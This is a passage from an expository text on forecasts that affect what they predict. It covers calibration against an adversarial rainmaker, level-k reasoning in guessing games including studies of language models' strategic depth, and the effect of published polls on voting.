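In a simple example, shopkeepers each want to set a price close to both the true cost of their goods and the other shops' average price, and they care equally about the two. Each has a private estimate of the cost, and all of them read a published forecast that is just as accurate as a private estimate. One shopkeeper's estimate is 100 and the forecast is 106, so her best guess at the cost is 103. Because the others have read the forecast too, she can also use it to predict their prices. In equilibrium, every shopkeeper sets a price two-thirds of the way from their own estimate to the forecast. She expects the others' estimates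 to average 103, so she expects their prices to average 105. She sets her own price halfway between 103 and 105, at 104, which is also two-thirds of the way from her estimate to the forecast.

If the true cost is 100, the forecast is 6 too high and the shops' average price is 4 too high. The average would be 3 too high if each shopkeeper cared only about the cost. Each shopkeeper is behaving sensibly, and a private estimate with the same error would have had almost no effect on the average.

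A published forecast can therefore do more harm than good. Suppose each shopkeeper cares four times as much about matching the others as about matching the cost, and that private estimates are typically off by 2 and the forecast by 4.

| Typical error of the forecast | Weight it deserves as evidence about the cost | Weight it gets | Typical distance of a price from the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| no forecast | – | – | 2.0 |
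| 4 | 20% | 56% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 1.7 |

The poor forecast leaves prices further from the true cost than they would be with no forecast. People give the better one far more weight than its accuracy justifies, but it still brings prices closer to the true cost. In this model, publishing a forecast is better than staying silent whenever the forecast is at least as accurate as a typical private estimate, however much people care about matching each other. The argument against publishing therefore applies only to less accurate forecasts.

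## From 1982: Forecasting against an opponent who reads the forecast

The forecasters in the earlier sections mostly publish a single figure for a single event. A weather forecaster publishes a probability every day, so people can judge the whole record. Since the 1980s, statisticians and game theorists have asked whether a forecaster can keep a good record even when an opponent who knows the forecasts chooses the outcomes.

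The usual standard for such a record is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster's record over 40 days looks like this:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0 points |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points |

The calibration score is the average gap, with each forecast weighted by how often the forecaster used it. Here the score is (10 × 0 + 10 × 20 + 20 × 10)/40, or 10 points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero.

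A forecaster is coherent if her probabilities obey the rules of probability and she updates them on the evidence. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that such a forecaster is certain in advance that she will be well calibrated in the long run. This is a problem if her forecasts turn out to be poorly calibrated, because she cannot adjust them to correct past errors without becoming incoherent. Dawid doubted that any set of initial beliefs would keep a forecaster calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out.

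### The rainmaker

The statistician David Oakes settled the question with a proof less than a page long. The argument can be framed as a game in which the forecaster states a probability of rain each day and an opponent, the rainmaker, decides whether it rains. Suppose that, like the contrarian driver, he makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every time she gives a particular forecast, it is off by at least 50 points in the same direction, so her calibration score is at least 50 points whatever she does.

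Keeping forecasts secret does not help a forecaster who follows a fixed rule, because a rainmaker who knows the rule can work out each forecast himself. Scriven's chooser defeats a single secret prediction in the same way.

In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985), the rainmaker uses the forecast to set the chance of rain. If the forecast is 50% or less, the chance is 50 points higher than the forecast. If the forecast is above 50%, the chance is 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 30% therefore brings an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% brings a 30% chance. No forecast equals the chance it produces, so no fixed rule is calibrated against this rainmaker.

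The philosopher Gordon Belot points out that fixed rules fail even a very weak test, which only separates days with forecasts of at least 50% from days with lower forecasts.

### Drawing the forecast at random

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found that a forecaster who may randomize can do much better, guaranteeing good calibration in the long run whatever the weather does. The rainmaker may know her method, the odds she uses and all past forecasts and weather, but he must choose the weather before he learns which forecast she has drawn. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected the paper without review on the ground that the result "cannot be true". The paper was published seven years after the technical report.

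Hart's own proof, which he first gave in 1995, uses von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Suppose the forecaster uses only the ten forecasts 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and the game lasts 1,000 days.

1. Imagine first that she knows the rainmaker's strategy, including any odds he uses. Each morning she can calculate the chance of rain and announce the nearest of her ten forecasts. Rounding adds at most 5 points to her score. Luck adds at most another 5 on average, because 1,000 days are enough for the frequencies to come close to the chances. She therefore has a reply to every strategy that keeps her expected score to 10 points.
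2. The game has a finite number of days, forecasts and kinds of weather. For such games the minimax theorem implies that if she has a reply this good to every strategy, she also has a single mixed strategy this good against all of them.

The theorem would fail if the forecaster could not randomize. In Matching Pennies, a player who knows the opponent's choice can always win, but neither heads nor tails wins against both of the opponent's choices. Hart's proof shows that N³ days are enough for an expected score of 1/N, so an expected score of 0.01 may take a million days. The proof does not give a method for choosing each day's forecast.

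Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple method. For each possible forecast, the forecaster records how many more rainy days have followed it than it implied. Suppose the 40% forecast has had three rainy days too many and the 50% forecast one too few. She then announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, so that the two imbalances cancel on average.

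Rain would increase the imbalance at 40% from 3 to 3.6 if she drew 40%, but reduce the imbalance at 50% from 1 to 0.5 if she drew 50%. Dry weather would have the opposite effects, so a rainmaker who has not seen the draw cannot choose weather that worsens her record whichever forecast she drew. The sum of the squared imbalances, which starts at 10, rises by about 0.4 on average whether it rains or not. If he saw the draw, he would make it rain after 40% and keep it dry after 50%, and the sum would rise by 1.9 on average.

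She can always find two such neighbouring forecasts, or one with no imbalance. Days with a forecast of 0% cannot have had too little rain, and days with a forecast of 100% cannot have had too much, so the imbalance changes sign somewhere between them. A variant that balances average errors instead of totals keeps the expected long-run score within half a grid step, or 5 points if the forecasts are multiples of 10%. Foster and Hart suggest calling the method "backcasting", because the forecaster only corrects her past record and never predicts the weather.

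### Counting nearby forecasts together

Randomizing no longer works if the rainmaker sees the forecast before acting, as happens with any published forecast. Foster and Hart had dealt with this case a few years earlier by changing the test. The strict score treats a forecast of 30.01% as unrelated to one of 29.99%. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) gives an example in which it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Scored separately, both forecasts are far off, but over all 300 days it rains on 90, or 30%.

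Smooth calibration counts days with similar forecasts together, giving forecasts less weight the further apart they are. The forecaster can then pass against the rainmaker who makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%. If she announces 50.01% and 49.99% on alternate days, it rains every other day, and all her forecasts are close to the true frequency of 50%. Foster and Hart proved that a fixed rule can achieve smooth calibration against every rainmaker, including one who reads each forecast before he acts. The rule needs to look back only a limited number of days.

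Sham Kakade and Foster had introduced a similar test, weak calibration, in 2004. At about the same time, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, proposed a strategy that protects the forecaster against a sceptic who bets on her forecasts. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits the basic idea to Leonid Levin.

Suppose the sceptic can buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if it rains, at a price equal to the forecast. Before she announces it, he has to say how many he would buy or sell at each possible price. If his demand changes without jumps, she can always stop him from making money:

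- If he would neither buy nor sell at some price, she announces that price.
- If he would buy at every price, she announces 100%, so he pays $1 for tickets worth at most $1.
- If he would sell at every price, she announces 0%, so he gives the tickets away.

One of these cases must hold by the intermediate value theorem, the same theorem that proves a self-consistent forecast of a single number exists. To obtain calibration, the forecaster imagines a sceptic who buys tickets at prices around which it has rained more often than forecast, and sells at prices around which it has rained less often. If he cannot get rich, her errors near each price stay small.

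The method fails against a sceptic who buys at every price below 50 cents and sells at every other price, because his demand jumps at 50 cents. If the rainmaker makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%, this sceptic gains at least 50 cents a ticket every day.

### One algorithm, day by day

*An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a fixed rule that a person could follow with pencil and paper. In the version here, the forecaster uses multiples of 10% and keeps a record for an imaginary colleague, who may choose between two neighbouring forecasts after seeing the weather.

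1. Each morning she finds two neighbouring forecasts where the colleague has not had too little rain at the lower one or too much at the higher one. If several pairs qualify, she takes the lowest.
2. She announces the lower forecast of the pair. (The higher one would do just as well.)
3. In the evening she enters the day in the colleague's books under the higher forecast if it rained and under the lower one if it did not.

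Against the rainmaker who makes it rain only below 50%, the first eight days go as follows.

| Day | Pair | Announced | Weather | Excess rain in the colleague's books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 10% | 0% | rain | 0.9 at 10% |
| 2 | 10%, 20% | 10% | rain | 0.8 at 20% |
| 3 | 20%, 30% | 20% | rain | 0.7 at 30% |
| 4 | 30%, 40% | 30% | rain | 0.6 at 40% |
| 5 | 40%, 50% | 40% | rain | 0.5 at 50% |
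| 6 | 50%, 60% | 50% | dry | 0 at 50% |
| 7 | 40%, 50% | 40% | rain | 0.5 at 50% |
| 8 | 50%, 60% | 50% | dry | 0 at 50% |

From then on she alternates between 40% and 50%. After 100 days it has rained 52 times. Her strict calibration score is very poor, at 56 points, because it always rains after 40% and never after 50%. But given the same weather, she would have been perfectly calibrated if she had announced 52% every day, and her actual forecasts differ from 52% by only 8.2 points on average. No perfectly calibrated sequence of forecasts is closer to hers, so her distance from calibration is 8.2 points.

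The distance stays small against any rainmaker because of how the colleague keeps her books. She enters a rainy day only under a forecast that has not had too much rain, and a dry day only under one that has not had too little, so no forecast's imbalance exceeds one day. With 11 possible forecasts, the imbalances add up to at most 11 days. The announced forecast is at most 10 points from the colleague's, which adds at most 10 days over 100 days. The distance is therefore at most 21 points a day on average. With steps of 1% and 10,000 days, the same argument gives a limit of about 2 points a day.

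### What the reader learns

These forecasts would be of little use in deciding whether to take an umbrella. They put the chance of rain near even every day, although anyone who knows the rainmaker's rule can work out the weather from the forecast. A walker who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% carries it on every dry day after the fifth and leaves it at home on every wet one.

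Foster and Hart answer that when the chance of rain really is about 50%, a walker with this threshold hardly cares whether she takes an umbrella, so she can switch gradually. Suppose her probability of taking it rises linearly from zero at a forecast of 45% to one at 55%. If the forecasts alternate between 49% and 50%, she chooses correctly on 45% of days instead of never, which is slightly less often than if she tossed a coin.

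Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful, even without a rainmaker. In a table by Foster and Hart (2023), rain falls every other day. One forecaster announces 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, while another always announces 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none).

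Against the rainmaker, however, every published forecast is off by at least 0.5, so no forecaster can get a Brier score below 0.25. Announcing a 50% chance of rain every day achieves that minimum, even though it never rains.

### How fast the errors shrink

Researchers measure these methods by how the total error grows with the number of days, T. For strict calibration with a hidden draw, Foster and Vohra's bound on the error grows like T^(2/3). Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, explains one way to obtain this bound. With m possible forecasts, rounding adds about T/m to the error and balancing the records adds about √(mT). The two are equal when m is T^(1/3), which makes each about T^(2/3). Over a million days, that means about 100 possible forecasts, and each source adds about 10,000 to the total error, or 1 percentage point a day.

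This guarantee stood for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, lowered the exponent by an unstated amount. They proved that a better method exists but did not give a practical one. Zhang then turned their result into a method that runs in reasonable time. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit improved exponent, 0.662942288. Dagan and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee an exponent below 0.54389.

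| Test | No method can guarantee growth slower than | Best known guarantee | Total error over a million days, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict calibration, draw hidden | T^0.54389 | T^0.66294 | between 1,800 and 9,500 days |
| Smooth calibration, forecast visible | √T | √T | 1,000 days |

The limit for smooth calibration took longer to prove than one might expect. If each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, a forecaster who always announces 50% will be off by about √T days in total after T days. But Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, showed that she can do far better by announcing slightly more than 50% when it has rained more than she forecast, and slightly less when it has rained less. Her new errors then tend to cancel the old ones, and because smooth calibration counts nearby forecasts together, the small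 changes barely affect her score.

Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, designed a rainmaker against whom this trick produces calibration errors. In a 900-day game, he sets the chance of rain at 50% plus 2.5 points for each day by which the number of rainy days so far exceeds the sum of the forecasts. If the excess is four days, the chance is 60%. If the forecaster announces 60%, the excess drifts at random, and if it reaches ten days, he makes it rain every day until the end, so she can never reduce it. To bring the excess down, she has to announce more than 60%. When there has been too little rain, the true chance is below 50%, and she has to announce even less. Her high forecasts are therefore too high and her low ones too low, a pattern that the smooth test detects. Ji and Gu note that the AI model GPT-6 Astra developed part of the proof ideas under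 their guidance.

### Forecasts in repeated games

The same methods apply when the opponent is another player with aims of his own. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), Foster and Vohra considered two players who meet repeatedly, each making calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and choosing the best reply. Over time, the frequencies of their joint moves approach a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which the players' moves may be linked and neither gains by departing from his part. Drivers who obey a traffic light are in such an equilibrium, because a driver who sees red expects the other to go and so does best to stop.

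If the players instead share one smoothly calibrated forecast that follows a fixed rule, and reply to it without abrupt jumps, they come close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every round. Foster and Hart's explanation starts from a fixed reaction function R, so that whenever the forecast is near some value c, the outcome is near R(c). Smooth calibration means the outcome must also be near c on average, so most forecasts must be close to a fixed point, where c = R(c).

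For the bridge, where the share of drivers is 90% minus half of the published figure, a service that knows nothing about drivers would end up publishing about 60% almost every morning. Simon's pollster had to know the reaction function to find the forecast that would come true, but this service needs only its record of past forecasts and outcomes, provided that drivers keep reacting the same way for long enough. Perdomo extends such methods to forecasts about individuals whose reactions may change abruptly.

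In a game, the forecast covers the odds of every player's moves, and a fixed point is a set of odds that are the players' best replies to those same odds. If Holmes and Moriarty replayed their journey every day and responded smoothly to the published forecast, the forecast would usually be near a 40% chance of Dover for Holmes and 60% for Moriarty. A forecasting rule that works for every continuous reaction has to find fixed points of arbitrary continuous functions, and nobody knows a fast general method for this when the forecast contains many numbers.

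## From 1995: How far people and language models reason about each other

Someone predicting a single contest between strangers doesn't have the long record that a calibrated forecaster learns from, so they need to know how many steps ahead the strangers think. For Holmes and Moriarty the chain of reasoning had no end, but real people stop after some number of steps. In the 1990s economists began to measure that number with a guessing game.

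The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in his *General Theory* (1936) compared investing to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average preference of all the competitors. A competitor who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects the others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same.

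Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, explained why a contest in which players choose numbers and try to match the average cannot show how many steps of reasoning each player takes. A player who expects an average of 50 guesses 50, and still guesses 50 after thinking about what the others expect. If the players aim at a fraction of the average instead, each further step of reasoning leads to a different number.

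### Two-thirds of the average

Nagel had groups of 15 to 18 people sit far from one another in a classroom and asked each person to write down a number from 0 to 100. The player whose number was closest to a given fraction of the group's average won 20 German marks, about $13, and players who tied shared the prize. Each group played four rounds. After each round, the players saw all the numbers and the average on the blackboard.

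If the target is two-thirds of the average, it cannot be above 66.7, so no player gains by guessing higher than that. If nobody does, the target cannot be above 44.4. If everyone sees this too, it cannot be above 29.6, and so on down to 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

| Target | Players | Average guess in the first round | Number that would have won |
|---|---|---|---|
| half of the average | 48 | 27.05 | about 13.5 |
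| two-thirds of the average | 67 | 36.73 | about 25 |
| four-thirds of the average | 51 | 60.12 | about 80 |

Nobody guessed 0 in the first round of the games with a target below the average. Nagel explained many of the guesses by assuming that players start from 50, the middle of the range. With a target of two-thirds of the average, one step of reasoning leads to 33, two steps to 22 and three to 15. In the games with targets of half and two-thirds, almost half of the guesses were close to the numbers for one or two steps. Only 6 to 10% of the players in each kind of game took three or more steps.

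In the two-thirds games, the average guess fell from between 33 and 40 in the first round to between 3 and 17 in the fourth, depending on the group. Nagel found little sign that players were learning to think further ahead. Counting from the previous round's average, she found that the most common depth of reasoning was still two steps in every later round. The guesses fell mainly because each round began from a lower number.

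### Models of limited depth

Economists turned this pattern into the level-k model. A level-0 player does not think about the others and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Each player above level 0 believes that everyone else is exactly one level below.

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) replaced this belief with a less extreme one. Its players allow for opponents at every lower step, but each still thinks that nobody else has reasoned as far as they have. The shares of players at each step follow a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average number of steps. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games.

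The table applies both models to the two-thirds game, ignoring the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.

| Steps | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy | Share of players in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 5% |

A two-step player in the hierarchy expects 40% of the others to guess 50 on average and 60% to guess 33.3. She therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7.

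The hierarchy predicts an overall average of 33.5, somewhat below the 36.7 that Nagel observed. Very deep thinkers in the hierarchy have an almost correct view of everyone else, so their guesses approach the winning number, 22.3, which is two-thirds of 33.5. In the level-k model, their guesses approach 0 and they lose.

Depth of reasoning also varies among people. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, studied a prisoner's dilemma that the same two people play for an uncertain number of rounds. They asked participants for their complete strategies and their beliefs about other people's strategies, and classified a substantial fraction of participants as level 1 or level 2. Participants with greater cognitive ability or more experience tended to reason at higher levels.

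### Publishing the forecast

These models predict fairly well as long as the players do not hear the prediction. Suppose a forecaster announces that the average in the two-thirds game will be 22. If every player believes this and guesses two-thirds of 22, the average is 14.7 and the forecast is wrong. The reaction function is R(p) = 2p/3, and its only fixed point is 0. Publishing each result as the next forecast would make the forecasts converge to 0.

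(If players may choose only whole numbers, a forecast of 1 also comes true. When everyone guesses 1, the target is two-thirds, and 1 is closer to it than 0 is.)

A higher forecast can be correct if only some of the players believe it. Suppose half of them do, while the others guess 36.7 on average, like Nagel's players. A forecast of 27.5 then comes true, because the believers guess 18.3, which brings the overall average to 27.5. If 90% believe the forecast, the correct one is 9.2. A forecast of 0 is correct only if everybody believes it. If a tenth of the players ignore it, the average is 3.7, and anyone who guessed 0 may lose to a player who guessed 2.

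Publishing the theory has the same effect as publishing the number. A player who reads that most people stop after two steps of reasoning will take a third. If every player reads the theory and knows that the others have too, it no longer describes the group.

### The 11–20 game

Players in the guessing game may not start their reasoning from 50. The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published a game in 2012 with a more natural starting point. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. Someone who does not think about the other player asks for 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps to 18 and three to 17. Most of the participants asked for 17, 18 or 19.

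*General Social Agents* (2025) notes that the game has no equilibrium in which both players make definite choices. A player who expects a request of 18 asks for 17 and receives 37. If a forecaster publishes "17", a player who believes it asks for 16. The game does have a mixed-strategy equilibrium, which a forecaster could publish without giving either player a reason to deviate, like the 1944 odds for Holmes and Moriarty.

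Asking for 20 always brings 20. Asking for 19 brings 19 plus a chance of the bonus of 20, so it is equally good on average if the other player asks for 20 with a probability of 5%. By the same reasoning, the other player must ask for 19 with a probability of 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 with 25%, which leaves 25% for 15. Every request from 15 to 20 is then worth 20 on average. Real players choose 17 and 18 much more often than this, so the only forecast that could stay accurate after being published is a poor prediction of what players do when they haven't seen it.

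*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament which shows that the deepest reasoning is not always the best. Each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. In every match, the player with more trips to a state won it, and the player who won more states won the match. The obvious plan is to make about 11 trips to each state. A player can beat that plan by giving up one state and spreading its trips over the others, and a rival can beat the new plan by giving up another state.

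Dagaev and colleagues used the number of strong states in an entry as a sign of how deeply the player reasoned. More than half of the 205 valid entries in the first tournament had five strong states, which they call level 4. After they allowed for age, education and other differences, level-4 entries scored 34 to 44 points more than near-equal splits in each of three tournaments. Entries at levels 1 to 3 did no better than near-equal splits. Entries with four or fewer strong states had only a weak advantage in the first tournament and none in the others. A majority is five of the nine states, so a player with four or fewer strong states must also win at least one weak state.

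### Beliefs about beliefs

People can follow longer chains of beliefs than they use in games. Psychologists measure this ability with stories and questions such as whether Ann thinks that Ben knows what Carol wants. They call it mentalising, or theory of mind, and count each belief or wish in the chain as one order.

In 1998 Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall gave students such stories. The students did well up to the fourth order and much worse at the fifth, although they had little trouble remembering the facts of the stories. Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues reported in 2015 that adults could follow at least seven levels. Their results suggested that people find this easier when they watch a scene than when they hear someone describe the characters' beliefs.

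Experiments with games give lower estimates of how far people reason about each other. In 2002 Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang had students play a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or go on, with different rewards at each stage. Before moving, each student had to predict the opponent's next move. Students tended to start by assuming that the opponent would not consider the student's later moves, and they changed this assumption only gradually as they saw evidence against it.

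One reason for the difference is that the reader of a story question only has to check a chain of beliefs, while a player has to build one, work out the best choice at each link and decide where to stop. Another reason is that reasoning more deeply does not help unless other players do so too. The best guess in Nagel's two-thirds games was about 25, so even a player who could follow seven levels of belief should have guessed that. Shallow play may therefore reflect low expectations of other players' reasoning as well as limits on a player's own.

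Simulations also suggest that reasoning more deeply soon stops helping. Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij let simulated agents compete repeatedly in games such as rock-paper-scissors. In their 2013 results, agents gained a lot from reasoning about their opponent's beliefs, and more from reasoning about what the opponent believed about theirs. Another level of such reasoning added little. This is easy to see in rock-paper-scissors, where, if the simplest player chooses rock, one step of reasoning leads to paper, two to scissors and three back to rock.

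### Language models on story tests

Researchers have given language models the same kinds of story. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of that time did worse as the chain of beliefs grew longer. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with a new group of adults on handwritten stories. GPT-4 matched the adults overall and outperformed them at the sixth order. Flan-PaLM, a Google model, came close.

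These models are now old, and their scores have the same limitation as the human scores. A model that can say what Ann thinks Ben knows may still be unable to judge how far Ann will think in a game. Guessing games test this more directly.

### Do the models adjust to their opponents?

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, repeated classic guessing experiments with five language models. They told each model who its opponents were and asked for 50 guesses in each situation. The table shows the average guesses when the target was two-thirds of the average. The last two columns are for opponents who scored high or low on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to check an answer that looks right but is wrong.

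| Model | Against students, as in Nagel's experiment | Against people with high reflection scores | Against people with low reflection scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 8.6 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 0.4 | 24.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 0.5 | 23.1 |

All five models guessed lower against the more reflective opponents, so they adjusted in the right direction. But they overestimated how far the students would reason. Nagel's students guessed 36.7 on average, so the winning number was 24.5. Claude's guess of 16.2 would have been right if the students had averaged 24.3, and Llama's if they had averaged 4.2. The two GPT models guessed only slightly too low.

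These numbers are harder to interpret because the instructions described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model may therefore have been imitating a student instead of trying to beat one. But the guesses are also too low as imitations of a student's guess.

The models also failed to find the best strategy in the two-player game. The lower of two guesses is always closer to two-thirds of their average, so 0 never loses, but the models' average guesses against first-year economics students ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. People often miss this too. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 10% of students and 37% of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

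Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the two-thirds game, with 50 guesses for each type of opponent. Twenty-one guessed lower against other AI models than against humans, with a typical guess of 0 against AI models and 20 against humans. The other seven, mostly older or smaller, did not adjust consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 against everyone, and GPT-4.1 nano 0.

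A guess of 20 is right if people average 30. Nagel's students averaged more than that, but some later groups of students have averaged about 29. So when these models knew only that the other players were human, they at most slightly overestimated how far people reason.

Kim also told the models that they were playing AI models "like you", and describes the results as evidence of self-awareness, but the data support a weaker conclusion. For 13 of the 21 models, the typical guess did not change between "other AI models" and models "like you", and the average difference was about one point. If its training text often describes computers as perfectly logical, a model could produce this pattern without any knowledge of how it makes its own choices.

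The belief that AI models guess 0 can also be self-fulfilling. Twelve of the 21 models typically guessed 0 when told their opponents were AI models. A public forecast of 0 would be nearly right for a group of only these twelve, but Nagel's students would have proved it wrong.

Some experiments find only shallow reasoning. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) reports that its models reasoned at levels between 0 and 1, below the people in earlier studies, though their guesses also moved towards the equilibrium over repeated rounds. Depth of reasoning seems to depend on model size. In Alekseenko and colleagues' tests of older Llama models on Nagel's two-thirds game, the smallest model guessed 53 on average and the largest 17.7.

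In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that models stick to one level of reasoning for each type of game. When four players pay into a shared pot over ten rounds, people contribute less as the rounds pass, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The draft covers only the Qwen 2.5 family, which is old by now, so its findings may not apply to later models.

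### People who face a model

People make the opposite mistake about models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment in which 72 students played the two-thirds game in groups of three for a £3 prize. The students guessed 29 on average against two other students, and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Some chose 0 against the models because they expected the models to reason well, and others because they expected the models to cooperate.

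The versions in the experiment, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, both guessed 50. The best reply to two guesses of 50 is about 29, so the students had been closer to it when they thought they were playing each other. The mistake didn't hurt their results, because any guess below 50 wins against those two opponents, but it would matter in a game that pays players for accuracy.

When Dagaev and colleagues added entries from language models to their campaign tournament, the human players hardly changed their plans.

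### Choosing how deep to go

A model can play badly because it cannot follow a long chain of reasoning or because it chooses a chain of the wrong length. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games that distinguish these two causes. Each level of reasoning, up to nine or ten, leads to a different move, so the move reveals the level. They also changed the numbers in familiar games so that a model could not repeat a published answer.

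In Zhang and Sarkar's version of the 11–20 game, players ask for 50 to 70 and earn a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for exactly 1 less. Successive levels of reasoning lead to requests of 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50. They tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. They either told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned or had it work this out from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right move.

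| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five players in a ring, each trying to undercut a neighbour | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay their bids | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Two players claim shares of 20 points | 49–88% | 1–3% |

When the models knew the opponent's level, three of them usually chose correctly. Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro did so even against opponents who reasoned nine steps deep, whereas few people go beyond two or three steps in games. Gemma 4 tended to fail against opponents at levels 8 and 9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest scores because, beyond the fourth level, it tended to stop one step short, though it worked out each reply correctly.

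The right-hand column comes from the test in which the opponents' moves were least random, so the history gave good evidence of their level. The models still failed badly in two of the four games. They were usually only one level off in the auction, but they were far off in the sharing game. They did better when they wrote down what the opponent expected them to do. Claude was right 40% of the time when it wrote this down and 19% of the time when it didn't, but it wrote it down in only 6% of cases. These figures do not prove that writing it down helped, since the models may have done so more often in easier cases.

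Knowing the opponent's depth of reasoning was also the main difficulty in the campaign tournament. In the round with 207 human and 207 model entries, people took all the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 of the nine states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models. About 27% of the models' entries were in the lowest category of reasoning depth, compared with 7% of the human entries.

But the result does not show that people in general outplay the best models, because the models' average includes some very small systems. Entries from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 averaged between 277 and 294 points, well above the 206.5 that an average entry would get from 413 matches. The human players were also volunteers recruited through YouTube and the researchers' social networks, and may have been unusually interested in such games.

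A player who cannot work out the opponent's depth of reasoning can use a mixed strategy, as Holmes did in the 1944 solution. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested whether models can do this in versions of Matching Pennies with unequal rewards. Given a random number generator, the models followed prescribed odds closely, but they did not reliably choose the equilibrium odds when they had to set the odds themselves.

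Several models made a mistake that people also tend to make in laboratory games, which is to choose an option more often when its reward rises. Suppose catching Holmes at Dover becomes worth 200 to Moriarty instead of 100, while Holmes's own payoffs stay the same. Moriarty should still go to Dover 60% of the time, because those odds make both stations equally good for Holmes. Holmes should now go to Dover only 29% of the time instead of 40%. If Moriarty goes to Dover more often because of the higher reward, a Holmes who knows this does better by getting off at Canterbury every time.

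Showing the models their own past choices did not solve the problem. If a model has the same habit wherever it is used, an opponent who has played against one copy can use that experience against the others.

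## From 2015: What published polls do to elections

In the imaginary elections that illustrated Simon's proof, each published point of lead lowered one candidate's vote by half a point and raised another's by 0.4 of a point. If real voters react that strongly, a pollster has to correct a forecast before publishing it, but if they react much less, the correction is small compared with the poll's other errors.

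Apart from the bandwagon and underdog effects, a poll can keep people at home by making the result look settled. In a race with three or more candidates, people may also vote tactically, giving up on a favourite who cannot win and choosing the rival they mind least. Tactical voters and bandwagon voters may both move from the third candidate to the first, so a change in the totals does not show which motive caused it.

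### Effects that cancel

Early laboratory studies found that polls had little effect on votes. Fleitas (1971), in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections*, ran experimental elections in which voters knew little about the candidates except their personalities. Poll results alone did not make people switch, and they did so only when he added material meant to stir their feelings.

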